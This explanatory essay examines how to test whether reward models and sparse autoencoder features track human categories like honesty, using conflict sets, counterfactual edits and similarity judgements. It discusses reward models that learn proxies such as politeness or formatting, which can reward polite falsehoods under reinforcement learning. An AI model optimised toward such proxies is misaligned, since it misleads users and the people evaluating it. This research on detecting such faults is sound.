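People could check a model's categories themselves if they could see what it had inferred from their choices. In July 2026, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas published a method for this in *From Weights to Words*. They point out that when a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume that the student wanted small classes, and never consider that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model does not assume that alphabetical order is irrelevant.

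A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. It then judges which option in a pair has more of each dimension. The program uses these judgements to find a direction in the representation for each dimension, and learns a person's preferences only along those directions.

About 900 people took part in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. Each made 20 choices. After each choice, some also saw three statements about what the model would infer from it. One group could accept or remove each statement, and another could adjust it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love".

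Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This illustrates the weak requirement, since a better inductive bias helps a great deal with only 20 choices. It is weaker evidence that the names matter, because the directions along which the options vary most, which have no names, did about as well as the named ones for films, though not for dilemmas.

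The table shows what people's edits added. Accuracy is in percentage points. Preference is how much people favoured the summary of their tastes that used their edits, on a six-point scale centred on zero.

| Type of edit | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference, dilemmas | Preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

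People who accepted or removed statements about films clearly preferred the edited summary, but the edits didn't make predictions of their choices more accurate. The comparison is inexact because the researchers recalculated accuracy with better settings after the experiment, while people judged summaries made with the original ones. Even so, people can recognise themselves in a description of their tastes that doesn't help predict what they will choose, so asking them whether a model describes them well is a poor substitute for testing its predictions.

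The method may also be less suited to judging language models' answers. Its dimensions covered about 15% of the variation among dilemmas and among films, but only 6% among these answers, where the dimensions overlapped more.

### Changing one property at a time

A more direct test is to change one property of an answer and see whether the model's category changes with it. Suppose the developers of a reward model find a feature that they name "accurate", and write four versions of the answer about painkillers. In this invented example, the feature has these strengths:

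| | Courteous | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong dose | 4 | 2 |

Correcting the dose raises the feature by 1 and adding courtesy raises it by 2, so the feature mostly measures courtesy. The developers wouldn't notice this if nearly all their answers were either right and courteous or wrong and curt, because the feature would be 5 for the good answers and 2 for the bad ones.

Hwang and colleagues used this kind of test on robots, swapping the colours of boxes to see whether a learned reward depended on size. The test is harder to run on text, because adding a source also makes an answer longer. Developers can reduce this problem by writing several versions of an answer, some with a source and some with an equally long sentence about something else.

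Researchers can also leave the text alone and change the features inside the model. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used two standard tests of this kind in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. One switches off a few features to see whether this removes a spurious association without harming the intended distinction. The other checks whether one attribute can be changed without changing the rest. Results on both tests varied with the design of the autoencoder, and training it on more data did not consistently improve them.

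In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma language models and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that raises or lowers autoencoder features to make preferred answers more probable. They then cancelled the adapter's changes either to features concerned with ethics, safety and honesty, or to features concerned with style, such as lists and punctuation. The figures below are penalties on the preference data, so lower is better.

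| Model | No adapter | Full adapter | Without ethics, safety and honesty | Without style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

For the smaller model, cancelling the style changes undid more than half of the improvement, while cancelling the changes to ethics, safety and honesty undid about 1% of it. The difference was smaller for the larger model. Someone looking only at the final penalty might have assumed that the system had learned to be more honest.

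One reason for caution is that a program sorted the features using their written descriptions, and its agreement with manual sorting ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement. The preference labels came from a reward model, so the result may reflect that model's preference for formatting more than people's. The adapter also damaged other abilities, with the larger model's score on a school mathematics test falling from about 76% to 0%.

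### Cases where usual companions come apart

Most honest answers are also polite, so a model can learn politeness instead of honesty and still do well on an ordinary sample. Suppose people and a model label 200 answers as honest or not. Of these, 180 are either both honest and polite or neither, and the other 20 are either honest but rude or dishonest but polite.

The model's answers match people's on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%. They match on only 8 of the 20 conflicts, or 40%, compared with 172 of the other 180 answers, or about 96%.

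A program that detects only politeness also scores 90%, because it is right about all 180 ordinary answers and wrong about all 20 conflicts. So we can't tell from the overall score whether a model has learned anything about honesty.

Twenty cases are too few to measure the problem precisely. With 8 agreements out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. To measure a rate near 40% to within 5 percentage points, the developers would need about 370 conflicts. If only one answer in ten contains a conflict, they would need a random sample of about 3,700 answers. Writing conflicts or searching for them deliberately takes less work.

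Overall agreement would also fall if conflicts became more common. If half of the answers contained one, agreement would drop from 90% to about 68%. Reinforcement learning could easily increase conflicts this much, since a reward model that scores politeness instead of honesty gives high scores to polite falsehoods. New behaviour of this sort exposed the faults in Tien and colleagues' robots, whose reward models had been highly accurate on held-out comparisons.

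A similar thing happened with real preferences. Helpful answers usually do what the user asks, but not when the request is harmful. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 training pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A model trained on the corrected votes scored 46.2% on safety and about the same as before on everything else.

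This reward model had learned the values of its raters, LMArena visitors who tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. The benchmark's designers had different values. A low score on a set of conflicts can therefore mean either that the model has the wrong category or that it learned from the wrong people, and developers have to read the original votes to find out which.

### Comparing judgements of similarity

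If a model divides answers as people do, it should treat answers as alike when people do. Suppose people see three answers about the painkiller: a correct and courteous one, a correct and curt one, and a wrong and courteous one. Most would probably say the wrong answer is the odd one out. If the two courteous answers are closest together in the model's representation, the model has grouped the answers by courtesy rather than correctness.

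Researchers have compared models and people in this way on everyday objects. The models sorted objects into roughly human categories but were poor at judging which members are typical. Comparing a reward model with people needs more care, because the score may use only a small part of the representation. Two answers could be far apart in ways that have no weight in the score. Multiplying each difference by its weight before measuring distance would show which answers the model treats as alike when it scores them.

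Similarity can't show how much a category raises or lowers a model's score for an answer. Reversing the sign of every weight would leave all these distances the same, but the highest-scoring answer would become the lowest-scoring one.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used judgements of similarity to find features that fail to activate on texts where they should. They took texts that activate a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the proportion of new texts that activated it. In an autoencoder with about a million features, they examined 1,347 that had passed an automated test of whether a description fits. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

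The new texts might have been at fault, so the researchers showed 102 texts to human judges without saying where each came from. The judges compared each text with examples that activated the feature. They called 79% of the texts that had not activated the feature indistinguishable from the examples, and 83% of the texts that had. The features were therefore missing cases that people would have included.

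A developer who sees only the texts that activate a "harmful request" feature may find that all of them are harmful, but won't see the harmful requests the feature missed. Most of the features tested did well, but the study excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. These exclusions removed about 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature autoencoder. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders.

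In the study's early trials, giving the language model a model-written description of the feature, along with the examples, made its new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think some descriptions were too general. For example, "fruit" would be true of every text that activates a feature for watermelons, but it would lead people to expect the feature to respond to apples too.

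### Why there is no definitive list

These checks are harder because a model doesn't necessarily have one true list of features. In the first autoencoder example, the pattern (0.6, 0.8) reproduced (3, 4) by itself. An autoencoder with only the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and K set to 2, would reproduce it just as well, with strengths of 3 and 4. The same representation can therefore be described with one feature or two, and nothing in it makes either description the correct one.

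In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in real models. They trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first, and it often split one feature into several. A feature for Einstein became "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these improved the smaller one, so its list of features had been incomplete. They suggest choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task.

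Even autoencoders of the same size learn different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers with which training starts. For Llama 3 8B, separate runs of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features.

More training data helps, but the usual measure of quality, how well an autoencoder reproduces the representation, doesn't show how much is needed. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the representation nearly as well, but in one case only 2% of the features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

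The disagreement between runs may matter less than these figures suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features recurring from run to run carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare details of wording. As a group, they often cover the same part of the representation in every run, and the runs differ only in how they divide that part into features. The choice between "accuracy" and "length plus accuracy" was similar, since both lists of features gave every answer the same score.

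So if "honest" is missing from one autoencoder's list, the model may still represent honesty, perhaps as a combination of other features. Developers can train several autoencoders and rely mainly on the features that recur. The evidence comes from autoencoders with thousands of features or more, so it is unclear how far this applies to the lists of 32 features that Movva and colleagues use.

### What a passed test establishes

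A test rules out the alternative categories it was designed to detect. If a model agrees with people on several hundred answers where honesty and politeness conflict, it isn't using politeness in place of honesty, at least on answers like those. It could still be using confidence or the presence of a source, which would need separate tests. Nobody can list every property that accompanies honesty, so a developer has to start with those that would do the most damage if the model used them instead.

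A model can also pass and still make rare errors. If it makes no mistakes on 300 conflicts, its true error rate could still be about 1%. Suppose it overrates one answer in 100, and a system writes 100 answers and returns the one the model scores highest. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is overrated, in which case the user may well see an overrated answer.

Agreement with people is also an unreliable test if their judgement is poor. A model that matched the villagers who thought fish feel nothing would pass a test of "cruel" based on their labels. The tester would also need to check how the model's verdicts changed once it was told that fish feel pain.

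A match between a learned category and a human one doesn't show where the learned category came from. A reward model might have acquired the category "honest" in pretraining or formed it from comparisons, and the finished model could look the same either way. Developers can find out by running the same tests on the language model before it receives any feedback. If it already separates honest answers from polite ones, the reward model only had to learn from the comparisons what value to put on honesty.
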